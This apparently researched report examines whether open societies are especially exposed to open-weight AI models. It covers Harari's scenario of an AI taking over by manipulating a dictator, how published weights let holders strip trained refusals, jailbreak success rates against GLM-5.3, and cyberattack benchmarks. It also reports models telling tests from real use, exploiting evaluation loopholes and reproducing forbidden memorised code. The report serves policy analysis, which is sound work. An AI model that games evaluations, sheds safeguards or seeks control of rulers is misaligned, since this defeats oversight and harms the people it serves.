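# Open-weight AI models in open and closed political systems

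## What does it mean to say that open societies are uniquely exposed to open-weight models?

An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, is an AI model that anyone can download, run on their own computers and alter. Its developer publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that it learns in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude 4, keeps the weights private, so other people can use the model only through servers that the developer or a partner runs.

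Many people call downloadable models "open source", which usually overstates what the developer has shared. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, sorts models into seven levels of access. At the first level, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the second, people can use it through an app, at the third through a programming interface, and at the fourth through an interface that also lets customers adapt it. At the fifth level, people can download the weights. The sixth level adds the training data and code with restrictions on use, and the seventh removes those restrictions. Most published models stop at the fifth level, which is enough for everything discussed here, because a person who has the weights can run and change the model without its training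 data.

People usually change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of data. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write medical notes, and a speaker of a minority language might fine-tune one to use that language. A criminal can use the same technique to remove a model's safeguards, the measures that limit harmful use. Developers build some safeguards into the model by training it to refuse certain requests or by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. They apply others on the server, where they can filter inputs and outputs, monitor customers and ban accounts. The server safeguards don't affect someone who runs a private copy.

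The marginal risk of releasing a model is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools, which is different from how dangerous the model is overall. A model that only explains what people can already find in any library adds little. But Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases can raise the total risk substantially even if each one looks acceptable alone. The risk also depends heavily on the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it, because defenders have roughly that long to prepare. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated the lag at less than a year.

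### Open models and open states

An open political system has competitive elections, independent courts, free expression and legal limits on what the government may forbid. In a closed one, rulers face no competitive elections and few legal limits on how they control firms, speech and networks. Real states fall along a range between the two, and holding elections does not by itself put a state at the open end.

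None of this is necessarily connected to whether a model is open. At present, developers in China, a closed state, publish the strongest open-weight models, while the leading laboratories in the United States, an open one, keep their best models closed.

Weights also do not stay in the country where someone trained them. Suppose a company in one country publishes a model, a person in another fine-tunes it to write malicious software, and the software shuts down a hospital in a third. Each of the three governments might be open or closed. "Open societies are exposed" could refer to the country of the publisher, the attacker or the hospital. People who worry about exposure generally mean the hospital's country, but most proposals for control concern the publisher.

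### Harari's case that dictatorships are easier to capture

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has made a prominent argument, in his book *Nexus* (2024) and in interviews about it, that closed states are the ones vulnerable to AI. Speaking to Nathan Gardels in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he described a dictatorship as a centralised information network, in which all information flows to one hub and all orders come from it. A democracy is a distributed network, in which companies, associations and individuals make most decisions without asking the central government, and elections, courts and a free press can correct the government's mistakes. He added that elections alone cannot correct those mistakes, because a government that controls the courts and the media can manipulate the vote.

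He then notes that no Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, but generals, governors and relatives assassinated, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. An autocrat has most reason to fear a subordinate who becomes more powerful than he is. A ruler who gives an AI a large part in government creates such a subordinate, which could control the state by controlling him.

Harari compared authoritarian states with democracies in an interview with the Romanian news site Spotmedia, *AI is not all good news for dictators*. He said an AI that learned to manipulate the US president might still face Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, large corporations and non-governmental organisations. In an authoritarian state, it would have to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual". Harari said in a recorded talk that the only thing still missing is enough trust in the algorithm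 among the people at the top. SuperSummary's study guide to his book *Nexus* quotes his description of dictators as "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield", and notes that he means it as a warning, not a prediction.

Harari describes one form of misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems that pursue goals their operators did not intend gain decisive power over people. His evidence is an analogy with human courtiers, which shows how autocrats have tended to fall and makes a fair case that an AI would have fewer people to fool in an autocracy. It does not show that a legislature, a court and a press would withstand an AI that tried to fool all of them at once. Harari also does not claim that democracies are safe. He told Spotmedia that democracy collapses if bots become the majority of voices in its public conversation, and he takes seriously the hypothesis that AI will favour centralised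 states, because it can process the mass of information that overwhelmed Soviet officials.

His argument also has little to do with who can download a model, because the ruler installed the AI in his palace.

### The reply: pluralism disperses capability too

Courts, governors, newspapers and companies can resist capture because nobody can give orders to all of them. But a government that cannot tell a newspaper what to print will also struggle to stop a programmer from publishing a model's weights or to search private computers for copies. If a model can help its holder build a weapon or break into a power company, many private actors in a pluralist society may end up with that ability, and they could use it without first winning over Congress or the Supreme Court. This spread of a capability to actors whom neither its developer nor any single government controls is usually called proliferation.

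This does not refute Harari. A state could be hard to seize from the top and easy to hurt from below. But it does suggest that the openness he counts as a defence is also a weakness, and the suggestion can be laid out as four premises:

1. Anyone can alter published weights, and nobody can recall them.
2. Open political systems cannot stop people from publishing or acquiring weights.
3. Closed political systems can stop them, and do.
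4. The harm from published weights therefore falls mainly on open political systems.

The argument in this form is a reconstruction. Its parts come from writers who had different purposes, and some of them would reject the conclusion. (The last line is really an inference, but it needs support of its own and so belongs on the list.)

The most widely supported claim is that publication is permanent. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call release one-directional because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which users download from the hosting site Hugging Face more than three million times a month and which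 OpenAI could not now withdraw. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also describes the access a release creates as permanent and widely distributed.

"Anyone" is too strong, however. Tse and colleagues expect the danger at the frontier to come mostly from well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise. They leave loss of control off their list of risks because they lack substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They also count the dispersal of capability as a benefit, because it spreads the power to build, test and govern AI beyond a few countries and laboratories. Much of the disagreement over open weights is about this dispersal, since it prevents a monopoly on AI by also giving strangers access to a dangerous tool.

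### Bostrom on policing and dangerous inventions

The closest source on what governments can and cannot stop is a paper about technology in general, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom imagines that a nuclear bomb had turned out to need only a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery. In his scenario, the United States might try to ban nuclear physics outside secure government sites. The ban would meet enormous legal and political challenges, and the Supreme Court would somehow have to find it constitutional. Students and professors shut out of their field would guess at the secret, and some would talk. Even if no American revealed it, scientists abroad would discover it for themselves.

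Cases like this lead Bostrom to hypothesise that, at some level of technology, the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make a gravely illegal act virtually impossible. No global authority can reliably solve coordination problems between states. Human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is in this group and cannot be deterred.

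Punishment after the fact is useless against such people, so he concludes that a state would need preventive policing, which means monitoring everyone closely enough to catch an attack while someone is still preparing it. His extreme example is a tag worn around every neck, with cameras and microphones whose recordings AI systems interpret in real time. He calculates that covering the entire world, at about $140 per person a year, would cost less than 1 per cent of world economic output.

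Bostrom comes closest to the four premises when he considers a state that refuses such measures because it values personal freedom or because its constitution protects privacy. He writes that such a state, however well its institutions worked otherwise, would resemble a "failed state" that shelters pirates and terrorists. On this view, legal limits on government make everyone less secure, and the claim that open systems cannot stop proliferation rests on the same idea.

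He describes weak preventive policing as a feature of the whole present world, dictatorships included, and does not say that closed states have filled the gap. He also finds the outlook for state control less clear online than in physical space, because encryption and anonymity tools keep spreading. In his example, an engineered pandemic that began in a free country could kill billions of people across every kind of state, and he regards the free country as at least as much a danger to the others as to itself. This weakens the argument that weak control in a country mainly endangers that country.

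Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, and he warns that the surveillance he describes could protect despots from rebellion. His examples come mainly from nuclear physics and biology. They apply to open-weight models only if some model makes mass destruction easy for a small group, and a thought experiment cannot establish whether any particular model does.

### Bremmer's curve

Ian Bremmer, the founder of the political consultancy Eurasia Group, uses a "J-curve" to relate a country's stability to its openness. Consolidated autocracies are stable because they are closed, mature democracies are stable because they are open, and the countries in between are the most likely to become unstable under stress. In the newspaper column *Can democracy survive AI?*, Bremmer (2025) predicts that AI will bend the curve into something like a shallow U, making both tightly closed and very open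 societies more fragile. He adds that the advantage could later pass to closed systems as a few governments and companies consolidate control over the most advanced models.

Bremmer therefore comes close to concluding that open societies lose, but in his account the damage comes from concentration, because whoever controls the data and the algorithms can shape what everyone else sees and believes. He places his hope in decentralised open-source models, which he thinks must prevail if democracies are to escape. In the version that the Nepali Times ran, he conceded in a single sentence that their success could also lower the barrier for malicious actors. The column is a forecast and offers no measurements. It is mainly useful for showing that a person can expect AI to hurt open societies most and still want more open models.

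### Exposed, more exposed, uniquely exposed

The claim that open societies are "exposed" has three versions of different strength, which are easy to confuse. Let R be the marginal risk of serious harm from published weights within a society, counting both the harm's likelihood and its severity.

| Claim | What must be true | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Open societies are exposed | R is above zero in open societies | Published weights add nothing to what people there could already do |
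| Open societies are more exposed | R is higher in open societies than in closed ones that are otherwise similar | Equal or greater added risk in comparable closed societies |
| Open societies are uniquely exposed | R is above zero in open societies and close to zero in closed ones, because of their political systems | One closed society where published weights add a serious risk |

Evidence that open societies are exposed does not show that they are more exposed than closed ones, or uniquely exposed. If a gang in Ohio used a fine-tuned model to defraud pensioners, its success would show that Americans are exposed, but not whether Chinese or Vietnamese pensioners are. If the same fraud also occurred in a closed state, open societies might still be more exposed, but not uniquely so. The societies compared must also be otherwise similar, because a rich country with widespread online banking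 offers a thief more to steal than a poor country with little, whatever their political systems.

### Control over release, acquisition and use

"Stop" is as vague as "exposed". A government might try to stop the harm from open weights at three points, each of which requires a different power.

Control over release is a state's power to stop developers in its jurisdiction from publishing weights. It applies to a small number of known companies, and it has to be used before publication because weights cannot be withheld once they are public. *Beyond the Binary* relies on this power when it argues that developers must not release a model they cannot release safely.

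Control over acquisition is a government's power to stop people in its territory from obtaining weights published anywhere in the world. To exercise it, the government has to act on networks, hosting sites and potentially everyone with an internet connection. This can work in part. Bengio and colleagues note that when a hosting site removes a model, many casual users will not find another copy, but determined users can still get one from somebody who saved or reposted it.

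Control over use is the power to detect and stop harmful use of weights that people already hold. Bostrom's neck tags are an extreme form of this power, but some milder forms don't involve AI models at all. He suggests background checks for staff in some biological laboratories, and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers. These measures could stop a would-be attacker whether the instructions came from a downloaded model, a closed one or a textbook.

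A government can have one of these powers and lack the others. If it can silence its own developers but cannot keep foreign weights out, its people are still exposed to models published abroad. A government with no control over publication may suffer little if it has good fraud investigators and well-defended hospitals. A fair comparison between open and closed systems therefore has to consider release, acquisition and use separately. Beijing's ability to forbid a company to publish and Washington's inability to search every laptop are not comparable, because they involve different powers. The comparison also has to distinguish the powers a government holds from those it uses, since a ban that Beijing could impose on its developers protects nobody while they keep publishing.

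## What control is lost when a model's weights are published?

The first premise is that anyone can alter published weights and nobody can recall them. The claim about recall needs little further argument. The claim about alteration is more complicated, because developers protect closed models in several ways and publication undoes some of these protections more than others. It also matters how capable the model is and who has the hardware to run it, since losing control of a weak model does little harm.

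### Safeguards before and after publication

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes the control developers lose when they publish a model's weights. The table lists the safeguards that depend on the developer's server alongside the two that are built into the model.

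| Safeguard | While the model is closed | After the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer applies them to everyone | They work only on servers whose owners choose to run them |
| Monitoring | The developer can spot misuse across accounts | A private copy sends nothing back |
| Vetting and bans | The developer chooses its customers | A private copy has no accounts to refuse or close |
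| Repairs | The developer can fix a weakness for all users at once | A repaired version appears beside the old one, which stays in use |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | Existing copies keep working |
| Trained refusals | They work alongside the filters | They come with the file, and its holder can remove them |
| Dangerous material left out of training | The model lacks some knowledge and skill | The gap remains until somebody fills it |

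Most of these controls depend on who runs the computer. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, also sells access to them and can filter whatever passes through its own servers. Someone who only wants a cheap assistant will probably meet those filters, but someone planning a break-in has reason to use a copy without them.

Developers also lose the ability to vet users when they publish a model's weights. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Z.ai gave vetted partners two weeks to test its GLM-5.3 model and then published the weights, after which it could no longer choose who used them.

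Losing the ability to repair a model may matter because a dangerous ability could escape notice before launch. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a developer discovers a dangerous ability after launch, it can add a filter to a closed model or take the model down, but once it has published the weights, it can do little more than warn people.

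The security firm Irregular found a milder flaw of this sort in GLM-5.3. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model repeatedly reached correct answers by reproducing code from memory, which Irregular had explicitly forbidden. Z.ai can try to train this habit out of a later version, but existing copies of GLM-5.3 will keep it.

A model's trained refusals are included in its published weights, but AISI says anyone who has the weights can often reverse them easily, and safeguards hardly impeded its own tests of recent open-weight models. Refusal training changes how a model responds but doesn't remove the underlying knowledge.

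Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Safeguards that run on the developer's server don't apply to a copy that someone runs on their own hardware. A company with the same doubt about an open-weight model would have to rely on the model's refusals and on leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

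These losses of control are also much of the reason people want open weights. A hospital that runs its own copy sends no patient data to a developer, and no developer can change or discontinue the model the hospital depends on. AISI counts both as benefits, along with safety research that requires the weights, including some by its own staff. But fraudsters who run their own copies get the same privacy.

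### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge by removing certain material from its training data. To add that knowledge, someone who downloads the model would have to obtain the material, know which parts matter and train the model on them. This takes more work than undoing the model's refusals, so the safeguard lasts longer. It won't stop somebody who already has the material and some skill.

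Filtering training data probably works poorly against hacking, because a model that writes and repairs software well already has much of what an attack requires. The flaw that lets an intruder into a network is usually a programming error, and finding it takes the same skill whether the goal is to exploit it or fix it, so filtering that makes a model less useful to attackers would probably make it less useful to defenders too. A developer can remove texts about breaking into computers, but removing programming as well would ruin the product. Filtering may work better in fields where the dangerous knowledge is narrower and easier to separate from the rest, as it could be in parts of biology.

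A test of the finished model also cannot show how much of the missing skill someone could restore with further training. For an open-weight model, how much they could restore matters more than the score at release.

### How far behind are the open-weight models?

Governments have mostly measured the danger of open-weight models through cyberattacks, which suit testing because an attack on a practice network either works or fails. AISI compared closed models with two open-weight models that were contenders for the lead when released, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

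One part of the comparison used 70 narrow tasks, such as working out what a program does without its source code or exploiting a flaw in a website. Eighteen tasks suit a person with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 suit a practitioner, and 8 suit an expert with ten years or more. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

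The other part used simulated networks. AISI reports only one in detail, "The Last Ones", which imitates a company with about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model normally made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

The institute estimates the capability lag by finding a closed model with a comparable result and counting the months between the two releases. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed by 6 to 10 months. By July 2026, the lag was 4 to 7 months.

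Two other organisations have made similar estimates. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's counterpart to AISI, judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry of the research group Epoch AI placed the later GLM-5.3 on the group's index of cyber ability.

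| Evaluator | Open-weight model | What the evaluator measured | Closest closed match | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 32-step network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 32-step network attack | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |
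| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ability | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber ability | The best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |

The fourth row does not fit the headline range of 4 to 7 months. V4-Pro did not get as far through the network as Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and was not among the best at hacking even then. The range therefore describes GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two open models. The institute treats the network results as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer networks to test on. It also cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or fails to keep a long plan going.

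The simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so they are easier to attack than a well-run company's network. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, and thinks it probably underestimates them slightly. Its figures apply only to hacking and don't support inferences about biology or any other field.

Press accounts have sometimes been more favorable. In *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), Axios rated GLM-5.2 as equal to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at carrying out tasks autonomously. Neither institute found it equal to models that recent on cyber tasks.

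Price is a clearer advantage for the open-weight models. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised rates, a full 100-million-token attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker who can make 40 attempts for the price of one may accept somewhat worse attempts, at least if the target does not notice the failures.

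### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, released Kimi K3 on its own servers on 16 July 2026 and announced that the weights would follow by 27 July. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested the model together and published their results on 23 July, when Moonshot could still have withheld the weights. The main test in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was ExploitBench. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, a model earns credit for how far it gets towards a working attack, and the last stage is running any code the attacker chooses on the target.

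Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent, while the leading American models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The gap was widest at the final stage, which the leading models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws and Kimi K3 reached on none.

Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average on "The Last Ones", compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the full attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models succeeded in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI conclude from that single success that Kimi K3 can attack small and weakly defended company systems by itself, if someone directs it to and gives it initial network access. Its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attack.

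For this comparison, the institutes switched off the American models' server safeguards to measure the most those models could do. The public cannot use them in that state, so the scores rank the models' abilities fairly but give a poor idea of what a criminal could get from each. The results are preliminary, and Kimi K3's place in the institutes' overall ranking is based on ExploitBench alone.

The Decoder suggests a possible reason why Kimi K3 is weak at hacking despite its strong results elsewhere. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training its own model on Fable's outputs. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about attacks, so a collection of Fable's answers would contain few examples of such attacks. If this explanation is right, safeguards on a closed model's server also limited a Chinese open-weight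 model. But the explanation is conjecture based on an accusation, and Z.ai soon had a model without the same weakness.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. The model scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's 24.4 per cent, according to company figures compared in Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The lower score agrees with the two institutes' measurement of GLM-5.2, which is some reason to trust the higher one. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the ability to develop attack code had more than doubled, according to the news site 日本時事新聞 in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

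The lag now depended heavily on the task. An open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had caught up with Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 at finding security flaws but was still well behind at exploiting them. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm flaws in code, Z.ai reported 84.5 per cent for GLM-5.3 and 83.8 for Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which gives the model a known flaw and asks for the attack, Mythos 5 led by 78.0 to 54.4, as Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. In July, AISI had warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. Within two months, an open-weight model had repeated part of that jump.

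Irregular set GLM-5.3 thirteen longer problems, attack scenarios based on real incidents in which the model had to choose a route, carry out dependent steps and recover when something failed. Pogorelec reports that the model completed three of them at least once and refused none, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate test, the model had to find flaws planted in open-source code. Code it had memorised played a part in roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, so such tests can overstate how well a model would do on software it has never seen. Irregular had also noticed this in closed models, so memorisation need not distort comparisons between open and closed models.

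Anthropic has published the harshest judgement of GLM-5.3. Its post of 29 September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that attackers using simple techniques could get past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The post concludes that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the cyber abilities available to malicious actors, and adds that defenders can benefit from it too.

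Anthropic competes with Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and sells closed models partly on the strength of their safeguards, so its finding that a rival's free model is dangerous and its own is not deserves some caution. CAISI, which sells no models, supports the part of the finding about capability. Its 17 September assessment, quoted by Fasano and colleagues, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The range of 64 to 100 per cent is Anthropic's own measurement, but Irregular's tests, which recorded no refusals in thirteen scenarios, are consistent with it. Two months earlier, CAISI and AISI had also found that Kimi K3's safeguards offered no effective resistance, so weak safeguards seem less likely to be peculiar to Z.ai.

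### What it takes to run one

The word "anyone" in the premise still has to survive the hardware. To run at a reasonable speed, a model has to fit into the fast memory of the chips that run it, and the memory it needs is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the size of each. Developers and users often shrink parameters to 4 bits, or half a byte, at some cost in quality. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters then takes up

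2,800,000,000,000 × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes.

Nvidia's B300, a data-centre chip, has 288 gigabytes of memory. Five of them would barely hold the weights, with almost no room for the text the model is working on, so in practice a user would want the standard eight-chip server. That server costs about half a million dollars to buy, or tens of dollars an hour to rent. A moderately successful criminal could afford to rent one for a weekend, and a company or a state could afford to buy one.

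Smaller models need far less hardware. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion parameters, which take up some 60 gigabytes at 4 bits each. A desktop computer with 128 gigabytes of memory shared between its processors can hold that, and costs a few thousand dollars. Because the model runs on the owner's computer, no cloud company has a record of the user, and nobody else needs to know that the model is running.

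The strongest models that outsiders have tested for hacking fall between the two. GLM-5.2 has 750 billion parameters, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, so it needs about 375 gigabytes at 4 bits. Irregular had no trouble hosting it privately. Cornelißen gives a minimum of 217 gigabytes for GLM-5.3 and calls the hardware hurdle brutal. That is true for a hobbyist, but a single B300 could hold the weights at that size.

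Altering a large model usually takes more memory than running it, which seems to support Tse and colleagues' view that the danger at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors. But only one such group has to remove a model's refusals and post the result. Everybody else can then download the altered copy, and needs only enough hardware to run it or an account with a host that does little to vet its users. Not everyone can alter the largest models, but anyone may be able to use an altered copy, so the danger may not be limited to well-resourced actors.

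One form of control remains when a model is so large that people rent a server with eight data-centre chips to run it. The company renting out the server can ask its customers who they are. This control weakens as smaller models become able to do what once required larger ones.

### What a release adds

The marginal risk of a release is hard to judge because it depends on what people would have used instead. GLM-5.3 scores 54 per cent on ExploitBench, 30 points more than GLM-5.2. By that measure, it adds capability for someone who would otherwise have used GLM-5.2, but none for someone who would have used Mythos 5, which scores 78 per cent.

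But a member of the public cannot get the version of Mythos 5 that scored 78, so GLM-5.3 should be compared with a closed model as an attacker would find it, with vetting and filters in place. Anthropic's own test attacks on Claude failed. If that is a good guide, the closed model would help an attacker very little, and most of GLM-5.3's ability would be new to an unskilled one. If closed models' safeguards were easy to get round, however, criminals would have had the ability for months. Publication would then add privacy, a lower price and permanence, which are useful to a criminal, but less so than the ability itself. The case against publishing weights therefore depends on how well the safeguards on closed models work.

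Human skill is another substitute. Axios, in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), pointed out that researchers can already find many of the flaws that models such as Mythos find. This lowers the added risk from states and established criminal groups, which can hire such researchers, but much less so the added risk from those who can't.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security writer Saxe thinks the substitution argument is about the wrong thing. He believes that no single task, such as finding flaws, limits most of the criminal economy, but that private AI agents could still change it deeply by helping with many tasks at once. One person could manage a team of agents through the stages of a break-in. A benchmark of isolated exploits would neither confirm nor refute his argument, which concerns what GLM-5.2 makes possible.

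Defenders can use the capability lag to fix software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. When GLM-5.3 came out about four months later, it could not help attackers exploit the flaws that had already been repaired.

Flaws still have to be repaired after they are found, and how much a four-month lag helps depends on how quickly that can be done. A browser maker can send its users a fix within days, but a hospital with a scanner that runs on ten-year-old software may need longer than any lag yet measured. A commentary in Lawfare argues that attempts to keep dangerous models from bad actors cannot succeed, and that governments should focus instead on improving the security of public and private systems. Even on that view, the lag matters because it determines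 how much time there is to make those improvements.

The baseline also moves with each release. In mid-June 2026 the best open-weight score on ExploitBench was 24 per cent. Kimi K3 raised it by 8 points in July and GLM-5.3 by another 22 in August. Together, they raised the score that anyone with the hardware could reach by 30 points in less than eleven weeks. Yet Moonshot could fairly have called Kimi K3's contribution modest, and the next developer to publish a model at GLM-5.3's level will be able to say it has added almost nothing.

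## Who publishes the strongest open-weight models, and why does China allow it?

Chinese companies made both of the models that raised the open-weight hacking score in the summer of 2026, and their open-weight models also lead in general ability. China is a one-party state that could forbid these companies to publish weights, but it mostly doesn't. On publishing, this conflicts with the third premise, which is that closed political systems can and do stop people from publishing or acquiring weights.

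### The release record

Meta, the American owner of Facebook, was the early leader in open-weight models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that many Chinese laboratories built their first models on Meta's Llama after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. They did not need Llama for long, and by December 2024 DeepSeek's V3 had nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, with 94.1 points to 95.5 on a composite of tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

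DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025 under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. R1 reasons step by step before it answers. Its ability and low cost surprised investors so much that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost more market value in one day than any American company ever had. Alibaba's Qwen3 followed on 29 April, Moonshot's Kimi K2 on 11 July and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 on 28 July, all under similarly permissive terms.

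On 4 December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues checked Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers. Among open-weight models, 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the best American one, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The only other non-Chinese model in the top 25 came from the French company Mistral. Developers can game such leaderboards, but only very one-sided gaming could produce this result.

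The Chinese releases continued through 2026, with DeepSeek's V4-Pro in the spring, Kimi K3 in July, Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 in August, and Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to measure how close such models came to the frontier. For each model, it measures the time between the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score and the day the open model's weights became public.

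| Weights published | Model | Developer | Country | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | United States | 71 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | China | 130 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | China | 95 |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | China | 64 |
| December 2026 | Ergo | Amazon | United States | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, the strongest open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, had 323. By this measure, Kimi is about three months ahead of Ergo. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

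Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo beat Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on Amazon's own unpublished tests, by 65.4 to 58.6 in software engineering. But Kimi scored higher on eight of the nine public tests in the same comparison, so Moonshot has the better claim to first place for now.

The lags in the table may be too short. Developers can tune a model to tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the scores in the table earlier with models they did not release. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

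### Publishers outside China

Meta published the weights of its Llama models, kept its next family, Muse Spark, closed, and then on 15 October 2026 published the weights of a version called Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) ranks the model first among US open-weight models, but Ergo overtook it within seven weeks. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and runs on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers. Its licence restricts some commercial use, which is one reason Chen (2026) could call the reversal conditional in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*.

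Meta had just launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it plans to keep closed, as Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Alexandr Wang, the company's AI chief, cited security and performance as the reasons. He also said that Meta would keep publishing good models, but not its strongest, according to Sina's *Meta首席AI官汪滔：不会开源最强模型，但会继续发布优秀开源模型* (2026).

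OpenAI does much the same. It published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 and sells access to stronger models that it keeps closed. Amazon published Ergo on 1 December 2026. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and is the first open-weight model Amazon developed itself, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Customers can download it or pay to use it on Amazon's cloud service (Millward, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, 2026).

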